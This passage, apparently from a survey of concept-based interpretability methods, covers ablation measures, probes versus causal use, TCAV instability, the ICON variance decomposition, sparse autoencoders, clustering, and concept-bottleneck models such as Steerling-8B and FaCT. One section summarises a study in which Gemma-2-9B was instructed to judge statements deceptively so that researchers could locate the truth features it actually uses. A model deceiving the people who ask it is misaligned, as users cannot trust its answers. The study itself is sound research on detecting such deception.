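| A | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 25.5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing each concept individually. B identifies the pair of concepts that best supports the score on its own, and C identifies the pair whose removal lowers the score the most. Each explanation is therefore the most faithful by one measure. None of the measures contains an error, so more accurate measurement would not settle the disagreement.

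Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. LACOAT's test removed one cluster at a time, and only 9% of labels changed in the inference task. This could be because the cluster mattered little or because other concepts made up for its loss. Removing clusters in pairs or larger groups would help distinguish between these explanations.

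Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a measure based on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice US lenders must send to explain the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed dividing the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved profile's score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. The procedure gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice accurately divides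 responsibility for the score, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to find an error or improve the application.

The choice of comparison also matters. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing a refused applicant with one who only just qualified, since the notice should explain why the application fell short. In an ablation, subtracting a full cluster mean compares a review with a nearly empty vector, while subtracting a centred mean compares it with an ordinary review that lacks the concept. The second comparison is needed to explain why a review was labelled positive when a similar one was not.

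## Concepts that are encoded but not used

A network's representation can contain a concept that the rest of the network does not use. A concept is decodable if a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the representation. Whether the network uses the concept is a causal question, which Matton and colleagues addressed by editing the concept in the input.

### Information that later layers ignore

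*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that unused information can be left over from earlier processing. For example, an image classifier might detect fur patterns while locating an animal's outline and keep traces of them that no later layer uses.

According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), many researchers have assumed that a linear probe finds features the network uses, and that only more complex probes risk finding features it doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations. How well a probe detected a property was not correlated with how much removing that property affected performance on the task. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. Linear methods could recover which broader category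 a concept belonged to, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) tests whether the features that encode truth in Gemma-2-9B are the ones the model uses to answer. The researchers instructed the model to judge factual statements deceptively and split its representations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with an existing linear probe for truth, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed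 about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

The contrast was weaker, 12% against 9%, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The first ranking also doesn't account for how active each feature is. Choosing features by both alignment and activity raised the share of changed answers from 6% to 18%. A probe can therefore help locate features that the model uses, but its direction alone identifies them poorly.

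### Stripes and size

Correlation between concepts can make an unused one look important. Let a network represent each animal by two numbers,

h = (stripes, size),

where 1 means striped or large and 0 means plain or small. The output is simply the second number. Adding stripes to an animal changes only the first number, so it has no effect on the output.

Suppose that 80% of the striped animals in a set of examples are large, compared with 20% of the plain ones. The average representations are (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), and their difference is (1, 0.6). This vector has length √1.36 ≈ 1.17, so a step of length 1 along it is about (0.86, 0.51) and raises the output by 0.51. This holds for every animal, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1, the highest possible. Comparing it with scores from random examples would not reveal the mistake, because the correlation between stripes and size is real. An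 ablation with this vector would also go wrong, because projecting it out of a large striped animal, (1, 1), leaves about (−0.18, 0.29) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.29.

A linear classifier does better here. The first number alone separates striped animals from plain ones, so the classifier gives the direction (1, 0). In the earlier brightness example, the classifier gave the wrong direction and the difference of averages the right one. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends the difference of averages for measuring sensitivity. The paper tested it on synthetic birds whose class depended on one body part, while the other parts varied at random. The difference of averages gave the strongest possible TCAV scores for the defining parts in all three networks, whereas directions from classifiers did so in only one. But the parts varied independently, so the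 difference of averages had no correlated concept to pick up. To make stripes and size independent, one would have to choose examples so that equally many striped and plain animals are large, which requires knowing that size is the property to balance.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that the underlying mistake is to analyse each concept on its own. Their method, ICON, analyses all the listed concepts together to find shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer classifier relying on a band-aid next to the lesion. It needs an auditing dataset of labelled inputs that the network did not see in training. ICON divides the variance of a layer's representations among the human-defined concepts, the true outcome and an unexplained remainder, and these shares add up to 1. The outcome stands in for relevant information missing from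 the list of concepts.

ICON first rescales all concepts, the outcome and each number in the representation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then applies partial least squares, which looks for two weighted sums that vary together as strongly as possible. One is a sum of the numbers in the representation, and the other is a sum of the concepts and the outcome. If the rows of H are the representations and the rows of C are the concepts and outcome for the same inputs, the method chooses weights u and v, each of length 1, to maximise

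covariance of Hu and Cv.

After finding the first pair of sums, the method subtracts the part of H that Hu explains and the part of C that Cv explains, then searches the remainders for another pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between H and C.

In the second stage, ICON divides credit among the concepts and the outcome. For each pair, it sorts these variables by the size of their weights in v. It predicts Hu from the first variable, then from the first two, and so on, and credits each variable with the additional variance it explains. If two concepts explain the same variance, the one with the larger weight gets all the credit. ICON then adds up each variable's credit across all pairs, counting each pair in proportion to how much of the layer's variance it covers.

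Suppose a later layer of the animal network keeps only one number, size, and the auditing dataset contains equally many striped and plain animals. Stripes and size then have a correlation of 0.6. A probe can still detect stripes in this layer with 80% accuracy by calling every large animal striped, and stripes on their own explain 0.6² = 36% of the layer's variance. If we leave the outcome aside, partial least squares gives size a weight of 0.86 and stripes a weight of 0.51, so size goes first and explains all the variance, which leaves 0 for stripes. If stripes went first, they would get 36% and size 64%.

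### A simulation with known causes

To check ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes from 100 concepts and trained 90 networks to predict an outcome. Two concepts affected both the image and the outcome. Another 13 affected only the image, and the other 85 did not affect the image, although 60 of these were correlated with a concept that did. They defined a concept's true importance at a layer as the share of the layer's variance that results from varying the concept. They gave ICON and seven other methods 500 images and 30 concepts per network. They measured each method's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between its estimated shares and the true shares, so the error ranges from 0 to 1.

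| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error of another method | True importance of concepts irrelevant to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier internal layer | 0.34 | 0.52 | 72–84% |
| Later internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 | 32–46% |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1–2% |

ICON's advantage came mainly from ignoring concepts that were merely correlated with a cause. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of such concepts grew 8- to 12-fold under linear probes but barely changed under ICON. ICON also needed only about 250 images for a stable result. It had no advantage at the output, because ordinary multiple regression works well when there is only one number to explain.

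The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the true importance is a share of variance, which probes and CAVs don't measure. A larger problem is that most of the true importance at the earlier layer belongs to concepts that affect the image but not the outcome, as the last column of the table shows. Even a perfect estimate would therefore give high scores to concepts that the network later discards. In the layer that records both stripes and size, ICON would likewise give some of the importance to stripes. Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept's share from layer to layer, because the network probably doesn't use a concept that fades before the output.

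### An artifact the model had never seen

In a test on photos of skin lesions, the researchers added a microscope-lens artifact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained one network at each level. As the artifact became more common in training, its share of the importance ICON gave to the listed artifacts and diagnoses at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and its contribution to accuracy rose to 7 percentage points.

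They then audited the network trained without the artifact, which could not have learned the shortcut, using test sets in which the correlation between artifact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on every test set, whereas the linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. Results were similar for a second artifact, a timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training. ICON stayed below 1%, the difference of averages gave about 9%, and classifier-based CAVs varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets.

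A network can respond to an unfamiliar mark without having learned it as a shortcut, for instance because the mark resembles something it has learned. Comparing predictions for the same photo with and without the artifact would test this directly. Still, the layer-by-layer results support ICON's interpretation. Both the clean network and one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanoma images encoded the artifact in their early layers, but only the second network retained it through to the output.

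### Binge drinking and brain scans

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that used brain scans to classify middle-aged and older people as binge drinkers or people who never binge. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe detected sex, body mass index, past addiction and binge-drinking status, which left open whether the network had found a sign of drinking in the brain. ICON attributed about 40% of the output's variance to sex and, after accounting for sex, almost none to binge-drinking status.

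When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, and it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. This supports the conclusion that sex was the main shortcut, but the retrained network is a different model, so the result cannot confirm in detail how the first one worked.

### The unexplained share and other limits

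The skin-cancer percentages above exclude the variance that ICON could not assign. This unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer in both the clean network and the one trained with 40%. At the output, it was 55% in the clean network and 42% in the other. A large unexplained share is a sign that the list of concepts may be inadequate, and probes do not measure it.

A second brain network estimated people's age. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to actual age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, leaving 22% unexplained. The unexplained part interests researchers most, because they hope to use the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of accelerated ageing. It could reflect disease, noise or a shortcut missing from the list of concepts.

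ICON can also leave variance unexplained because it only detects linear relationships. In the square with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, neither coordinate correlates with stripes, so stripes would get a share of 0 even though the four animals are separate. The size of the remainder doesn't show whether a concept is missing or has a shape that ICON cannot detect.

The result also depends on the auditing dataset. A concept that never varies in the dataset explains no variance, so if none of the photos contained the microscope artifact, that shortcut would score 0 even in a network that relies on it.

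A concept's share of variance can differ from the effect of changing that concept. Suppose the animal network's output were 0.6 × size + 0.4 × stripes. Adding stripes would then change the output two-thirds as much as making the animal large. But with a correlation of 0.6 between size and stripes, the allocation rule would first assign 87% of the variance to size, leaving 13% for stripes. The rule reduces false alarms but underrates weaker concepts that the network does use. Rane and colleagues present ICON as a way to screen for suspect concepts, and advise confirming them with targeted tests.

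### Why CAV scores are unstable

A TCAV score should be neutral for an unused concept, but it also depends on the random examples used to train the CAV. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive.

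In the animal network that uses only size, chance differences between examples might tilt the CAV for stripes to (1, 0.01) in one run and (1, −0.01) in the next. Both sensitivities are tiny, but the first is positive for every animal and the second is negative, so the score jumps from 1 to 0. Adding examples makes the tilt smaller, but its sign can still change between runs. Scores can therefore be least stable for concepts that a network does not use. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs, and the paper recommends many runs of modest size over a single large one.

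Scores also vary between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently layers show a concept raising or lowering a class score, on a scale from 0 (the layers split evenly) to 1 (all layers match). For a classifier of ordinary photos, the average over 6 classes and 16 concepts was 0.87. Only 2% of cases were even splits, but 14% scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest.

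The same researchers trained a network to detect striped triangles in images where only triangles could be red. The TCAV score for red was high, but this was likely a false positive, because the network detected all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images and so evidently did not need the colour. The network may still have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle. The simpler explanation is that the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in partly similar directions, as stripes and size do in the difference of averages.

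The choice of negative examples affected the CAVs for medical concepts in a skin-cancer network. With random images as negatives, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, so Nicolson and colleagues instead used images that lacked the concept. Accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular blood vessels, now often resembled each other more than they resembled the CAVs for other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this, and they consider neither set of CAVs fit for interpretation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found more generally that different example datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model.

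### What clusters can and cannot show

Assigning an input to a cluster also describes only what the network encodes. If half the animals are striped, k-means with two clusters fits the animal network's representations equally well whether it separates striped from plain or large from small. If the network encoded stripes on a larger scale, k-means would separate striped from plain, even though stripes still had no effect on the output.

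An explanation based on the striped cluster would look convincing because 80% of its members are large, so membership usually predicts the output. The two clusters would also account for 68% of the layer's variance. Entering cluster membership into ICON as a concept would not show whether the network uses it, because k-means chooses clusters to explain as much variance as possible.

The ablation test that Yu and colleagues used can also give misleading results when concepts are correlated, even with a centred vector. The striped cluster's mean minus the overall mean is (0.5, 0.3), and subtracting this vector from a large striped animal lowers the output from 1 to 0.7. Comparing individual animals is more informative. Large animals get the same output in both clusters, while large and small animals in the same cluster get different outputs, so the output depends on size rather than cluster.

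Such comparisons matter most for clusters from earlier layers, which are more likely to reflect properties that the network later discards.

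## Choosing concepts in advance or discovering them

ICON, like a probe or a CAV, can only assess concepts chosen in advance, so someone has to suspect a shortcut before the method can find it. Clustering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require this, but the groups and directions they find may not include the concept an analyst wants to examine.

### Questions about known concepts

Discovering concepts with an SAE saves no labelling when the analyst already knows which concept to test. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a brain-scan classifier uses the patient's sex. The analyst can label some scans by sex and test the network with that human-defined concept, as Rane and colleagues did for binge drinking. An analyst using an SAE would need the same labels to find which units, if any, respond to sex.

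An SAE can also miss the concept altogether, because its training only rewards accurate reconstruction. Suppose sex shifts a scan's representation by 0.1 and another property shifts it by 1. Leaving out sex adds 0.01 to the squared error on each scan it affects, while leaving out the other property adds 1. If the SAE has room for only one more unit, training will favour the other property. Researchers can still look for the small shift by training a probe on labels for sex.

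*Position* (2025) uses this difference to explain why evaluations of SAEs disagree. It finds that recent negative results come from tasks that involve acting on known concepts. One benchmark measures how accurately a method detects concepts in 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks. The concepts are chosen and the texts labeled in advance, so a probe can learn each concept directly, whereas an SAE must already contain a matching unit. The positive results come from open questions, such as which concepts predict engagement with news headlines.

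Probes are most useful for testing whether a concept is present. Their labels help less in determining whether the network uses the concept. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the SAE features that best matched a truth probe changed few answers unless the model's output was also sensitive to those features.

### Finding what nobody listed

The argument for discovering concepts is that it can find ones nobody would have thought to test. ACE showed that a network recognised basketball mainly by the players' jerseys, and clustering BERT's representations revealed a group that combined female family roles with "housekeeper" and "maid".

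*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests discovery more systematically. On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with human-labelled objects, SAEs trained without labels recovered the labelled concepts better than k-means and two methods that factorize the representations. In another experiment, on pairs of mimic subspecies that look alike, the researchers ranked SAE units with a modified version of AUC-ROC. Standard AUC-ROC is the probability that a unit is more active on a random image of one subspecies than on a random image of the other. Traits already known to distinguish the subspecies ranked high, although the method had only the species labels.

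This approach is useful because people can choose the question and use the SAE to find candidate answers. But both experiments tested the method on concepts that people already knew. A method could recover familiar traits and still miss unfamiliar ones. A biologist would also have to check any new trait on further specimens.

Discovery also depends on assumptions about what a concept looks like in latent space. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each SAE design suits a particular arrangement of concepts. The paper tests SAEs on two arrangements that can break these assumptions, one where some concepts take up more dimensions than others and one where no flat boundary separates the concepts, as with the striped and plain animals at opposite corners. An analyst using an SAE doesn't have to choose the concepts, but the choice of SAE affects which ones it can find.

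### One cluster or several units

An SAE computes an activation for each of its units and rebuilds the representation from them:

u = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary. Training reduces the distance between h and ĥ while keeping most activations at 0, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of units to be active.

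Suppose a news story about the sale of a baseball club has the representation (3, 2), where the first number stands for baseball and the second for business. An SAE with a unit for each topic gives them activations of 3 and 2. A clustering method with centres at (3, 0) for baseball and (0, 3) for business assigns the story to only one cluster. The story is 2 from the baseball centre and about 3.2 from the business centre, so it is assigned to baseball, and the explanation leaves out business.

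A third cluster for the business of baseball would solve this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties that can each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations, all of which an SAE can describe with ten units. A cluster gives a shorter explanation, because the reader examines one group instead of a list of active units with different strengths.

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B, using VQLC and an SAE that others had trained for this model. As in their test of label changes, they either projected out the average representation of the tokens that share a top unit or switched off the top units. The table shows how much each edit changed the model's confidence.

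| Dataset | VQLC concept removed | Average for the top SAE unit removed | Top five SAE units switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |

VQLC had a larger effect than the averaged SAE unit on all three datasets, changing 60% of the news labels, 44% of the review labels and 57% of the toxicity labels. Yu and colleagues conclude that VQLC's concepts contain more of the information the model uses for the task.

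The comparison is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because limiting each token to its top unit removes the main advantage of an SAE, that several units can describe one token. In the story about the baseball club, business would disappear from the SAE's explanation too. The averages also represent the units poorly. When the researchers edited the units themselves, switching off five had a slightly larger effect on toxic comments than removing a VQLC concept. On news topics with Gemma-3-4B, switching off the single top unit changed confidence by 0.197, compared with 0.180 for VQLC and only 0.021 for the averaged version of the same SAE.

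VQLC also had an advantage because it learned its 400 codes from the task's training data, while the SAE came from a general-purpose collection. A comparison with an SAE trained on the same reviews would be fairer. Both methods also removed full averages instead of centred ones.

Yu and colleagues also report that VQLC makes better use of its concepts. On news topics, it had 399 concepts with an "active rate" of 0.89 on the test data, compared with 1,834 concepts and a rate of 0.38 for the SAE. If the rate is the share of concepts that occur in the test data, about 690 of the SAE's concepts occur there and about 355 of VQLC's, so the SAE's lower rate would partly reflect its longer list.

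The researchers tried to keep more of the SAE's detail by treating each set of five top units as a concept. This produced 176,251 concepts for the news data, but removing their averages had only half the effect of removing the averages for single units. Groups this specific contain very few tokens each, so combinations of units don't convert well into clusters.

### The cost of labels and names

A single human-defined concept can take little work, since 30 images were sometimes enough for a CAV. The work grows with the number of concepts and the amount of data to label. In the largest effort so far, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs built a concept library to train the language model Steerling-8B.

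The researchers divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one with its topics, purpose and tone. They turned the resulting 14 million different tags into vectors with a separate text model and sorted them into 80,000 clusters with k-means. They then discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters and merged the remaining ones that had nearly the same meaning. The final library has 33,732 concepts, including a small number that they listed by hand, such as kinds of tone. They then trained a smaller model to assign the concepts and used it to label 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

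Most of these concepts therefore came from clustering but are predefined for Steerling. The researchers clustered descriptions of text instead of a network's representations, so they could name the clusters before the model existed. Automation makes the labels less accurate. When a language model rated the concepts' relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, those derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, and those the smaller model assigned to new passages averaged 2.94.

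Discovering concepts doesn't require concept labels, but it can be demanding in other ways. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes training SAEs at scale as so demanding that few are publicly available. Its own SAE experiments covered only a late layer of CLIP and some layers of Gemma. Clustering can be much less demanding, as VQLC's scaling test showed. With either method, someone still has to work out what the results mean, and this is harder to automate for an SAE because it has thousands of units.

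A human-defined concept has a name from the start, but that name may not match what the network computes. Guide Labs tested its names on people. Nine annotators first saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and judged the words incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people scored 3.50. The name of a similar but different concept scored 2.72.

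These results support the names as descriptions of text, though the sample is too small to confirm all 33,732 names. To test whether Steerling's vectors match the names, the researchers listed the words that each concept's vector made more likely and had a language model rate how well they fitted the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Discovered units have no intended meaning to compare with, so a description may fit poorly because it is wrong or because the unit has no simple meaning.

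### Stability and comparisons between models

A list of human-defined concepts stays the same when the network changes, which makes networks easy to compare. Guide Labs used one library for models of many sizes, some of which predicted the next token while others filled in hidden tokens. It found that larger models detected the concepts more accurately, whereas training on more text mainly improved the match between a concept's vector and its name.

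Measurements of a concept can vary even when its name stays the same. CAVs vary with the random examples used to train them, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that different example datasets led to very different explanations. But researchers can at least see that two results for "stripes" disagree. With discovered concepts, they first have to decide which unit or cluster in one model corresponds to which in another, and a poor match can look like a real difference between the models.

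The same problem arises when researchers train an SAE twice on one model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs with different random seeds found different sets of units. In the same work, random baselines did as well as trained SAEs at detecting concepts and changing the model's output. However, when Klotz and colleagues edited single attributes in images, trained SAEs responded far more reliably than untrained ones.

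*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured stability on an image classifier by comparing SAEs that had the same dictionary size but allowed 8, 16 or 32 units to be active at once. The dictionaries' similarity score was 0.76 at an earlier layer and 0.70 at a late one. The paper compares this with a published score of 0.5 for SAEs with different seeds, but that score comes from other models and data. *FaCT*'s own experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the seed because it varied the number of active units.

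Yu and colleagues repeated VQLC's training with three seeds. On news topics with RoBERTa, the average change in confidence was 0.726, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds. The method was therefore about equally effective each time, but two runs could achieve the same average with different concepts. The starting codes mattered more than the seed. On film reviews with RoBERTa, removing a concept changed 46% of labels when the starting codes were spread out and 29% when they were random. Researchers who want to rely on a particular cluster could check how often the same tokens are grouped together in repeated runs.

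### Named concepts with room for others

A fixed list of concepts is rarely complete. ICON left much of the variance in the skin-cancer networks unexplained, and in a concept bottleneck, information that the list misses can leak into the scores of the listed concepts. Steerling keeps this information separate by splitting its final representation into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual.

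The known part is a sum of vectors for the 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by the probability that the concept is present. The unknown part has the same form but uses about 100,000 concepts that the model learns during training. The residual is whatever these two parts don't capture.

Labels apply to whole passages, so they don't show which word expresses a concept. Guide Labs solves this by training on the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage. If a passage has two hidden tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 of expressing the concept, the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The unknown concepts learn to reproduce what remains of the representation after subtracting the vectors of the correct known concepts. Training also penalizes unknown concepts that vary together with known ones. In the later version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts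 can contribute to each token.

The contributions of the three parts add up exactly to the score for a word, but this alone is weak evidence that the concepts matter. The residual is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up even if the concept vectors were random. Guide Labs therefore measures the share of the scores that comes from concepts:

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).

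The combined share of known and unknown concepts averaged 87.6% after the second stage of training, leaving 12.4% for the residual. This share doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. For example, known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual could contribute 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5, or 0.5, 3.0 and 0.5. Both give a share of 87.5%, but in the second case most of the score comes from unnamed concepts.

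The share can also be misleading when large contributions have opposite signs. If the known part contributes 5, the unknown part −4 and the residual 1, the share is 90%, yet the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2. Reporting the three contributions separately would avoid both problems.

The known and unknown concepts were hard to keep separate. Late in the first stage of training, the two parts began to encode some of the same information as the model relied more on its own concept predictions and less on the correct labels. Changes in the second stage reduced this overlap by 19% on the researchers' measure. Any overlap makes attribution less clear, because some of the credit for a known concept may go to an unknown one.

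Naming a vector also didn't guarantee that it could steer the model's text. When the researchers added a concept's vector to the first version's representations, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. The model had not been trained with such edits. After the researchers trained it on about 400 million tokens with these edits included, both the presence of the target concept and the quality of the text improved.

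Steerling has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the differences in score don't show how much performance Steerling loses by being interpretable. Better evidence comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the concept layer. Adding the layer caused a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. The layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models are a poor guide to the loss in Steerling. Training a second 8-billion-parameter model without the layer would measure that loss directly.

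### Building discovered concepts into the model

FaCT goes further toward discovery, because nobody chooses any of its concepts. Like the bottlenecks with discovered concepts in *Concepts from Representations*, it uses them to compute its predictions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start from a trained image classifier, insert an SAE at one layer, and compute the rest of the network from the SAE's reconstruction alone. There is no residual, so the later layers can't use any information that the SAE loses. Even so, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%, and the SAE added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

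The method needs a special kind of network, called B-cos, in which every layer is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. With the usual setting, a unit with weights w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|,

where cos(w, x) measures how well the input's direction matches the weights. Suppose two concepts have activations x = (4, 3) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The sum w · x is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. Multiplying the weights by 0.96 gives 0.576 and 0.768, and each concept contributes 2.304. Later layers work the same way, and none of them adds a constant, so the contributions of all the concepts add up exactly to the score for a class.

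A concept's exact contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. If the second activation drops to 0, the input becomes (4, 0), the cosine falls to 0.6, and the output is 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. The output falls by 3.168, more than the concept's contribution of 2.304, because the weight on the other concept also changes. In Steerling, the last step has fixed weights, so subtracting a concept's part from the final representation changes a word's score by exactly that concept's contribution.

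In practice, FaCT's contributions ranked concepts by importance better than two other methods did. When the researchers deleted concepts from most to least important, the class score and overall accuracy fell faster with FaCT's ranking. At earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a small set of concepts was active on every image. The researchers think these concepts act as an average representation. Such a concept can contribute a lot to the score for "school bus" without explaining why the image isn't a taxi. FaCT's ranking still did best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

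All classes share the same concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. For a photo of basketball that the network classified as volleyball, concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to the scores for both sports. CRAFT, which finds concepts separately for each class, produced a "floor" concept for each sport without any link between them.

People named the concepts in that example by looking at the images. An automatic method that matches concepts to common English words produced sensible labels such as "balls" and "jerseys", but labeled the sports shirt "rugby" and the limbs "flexible", even when the researchers picked the best of three suggestions for each concept.

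Thirty-eight volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the network's individual channels, but some concepts still scored low. Highlighting the relevant part of each image raised the scores of concepts that had received 2.5 out of 5 or less without it, by about half a point in the earlier layer. Some of that rise may be chance, because concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

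Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation need not be interpretable. They leave open whether a network could perform as well without uninterpretable concepts. A human-defined list leaves such concepts out, but the network may need the information they contain.
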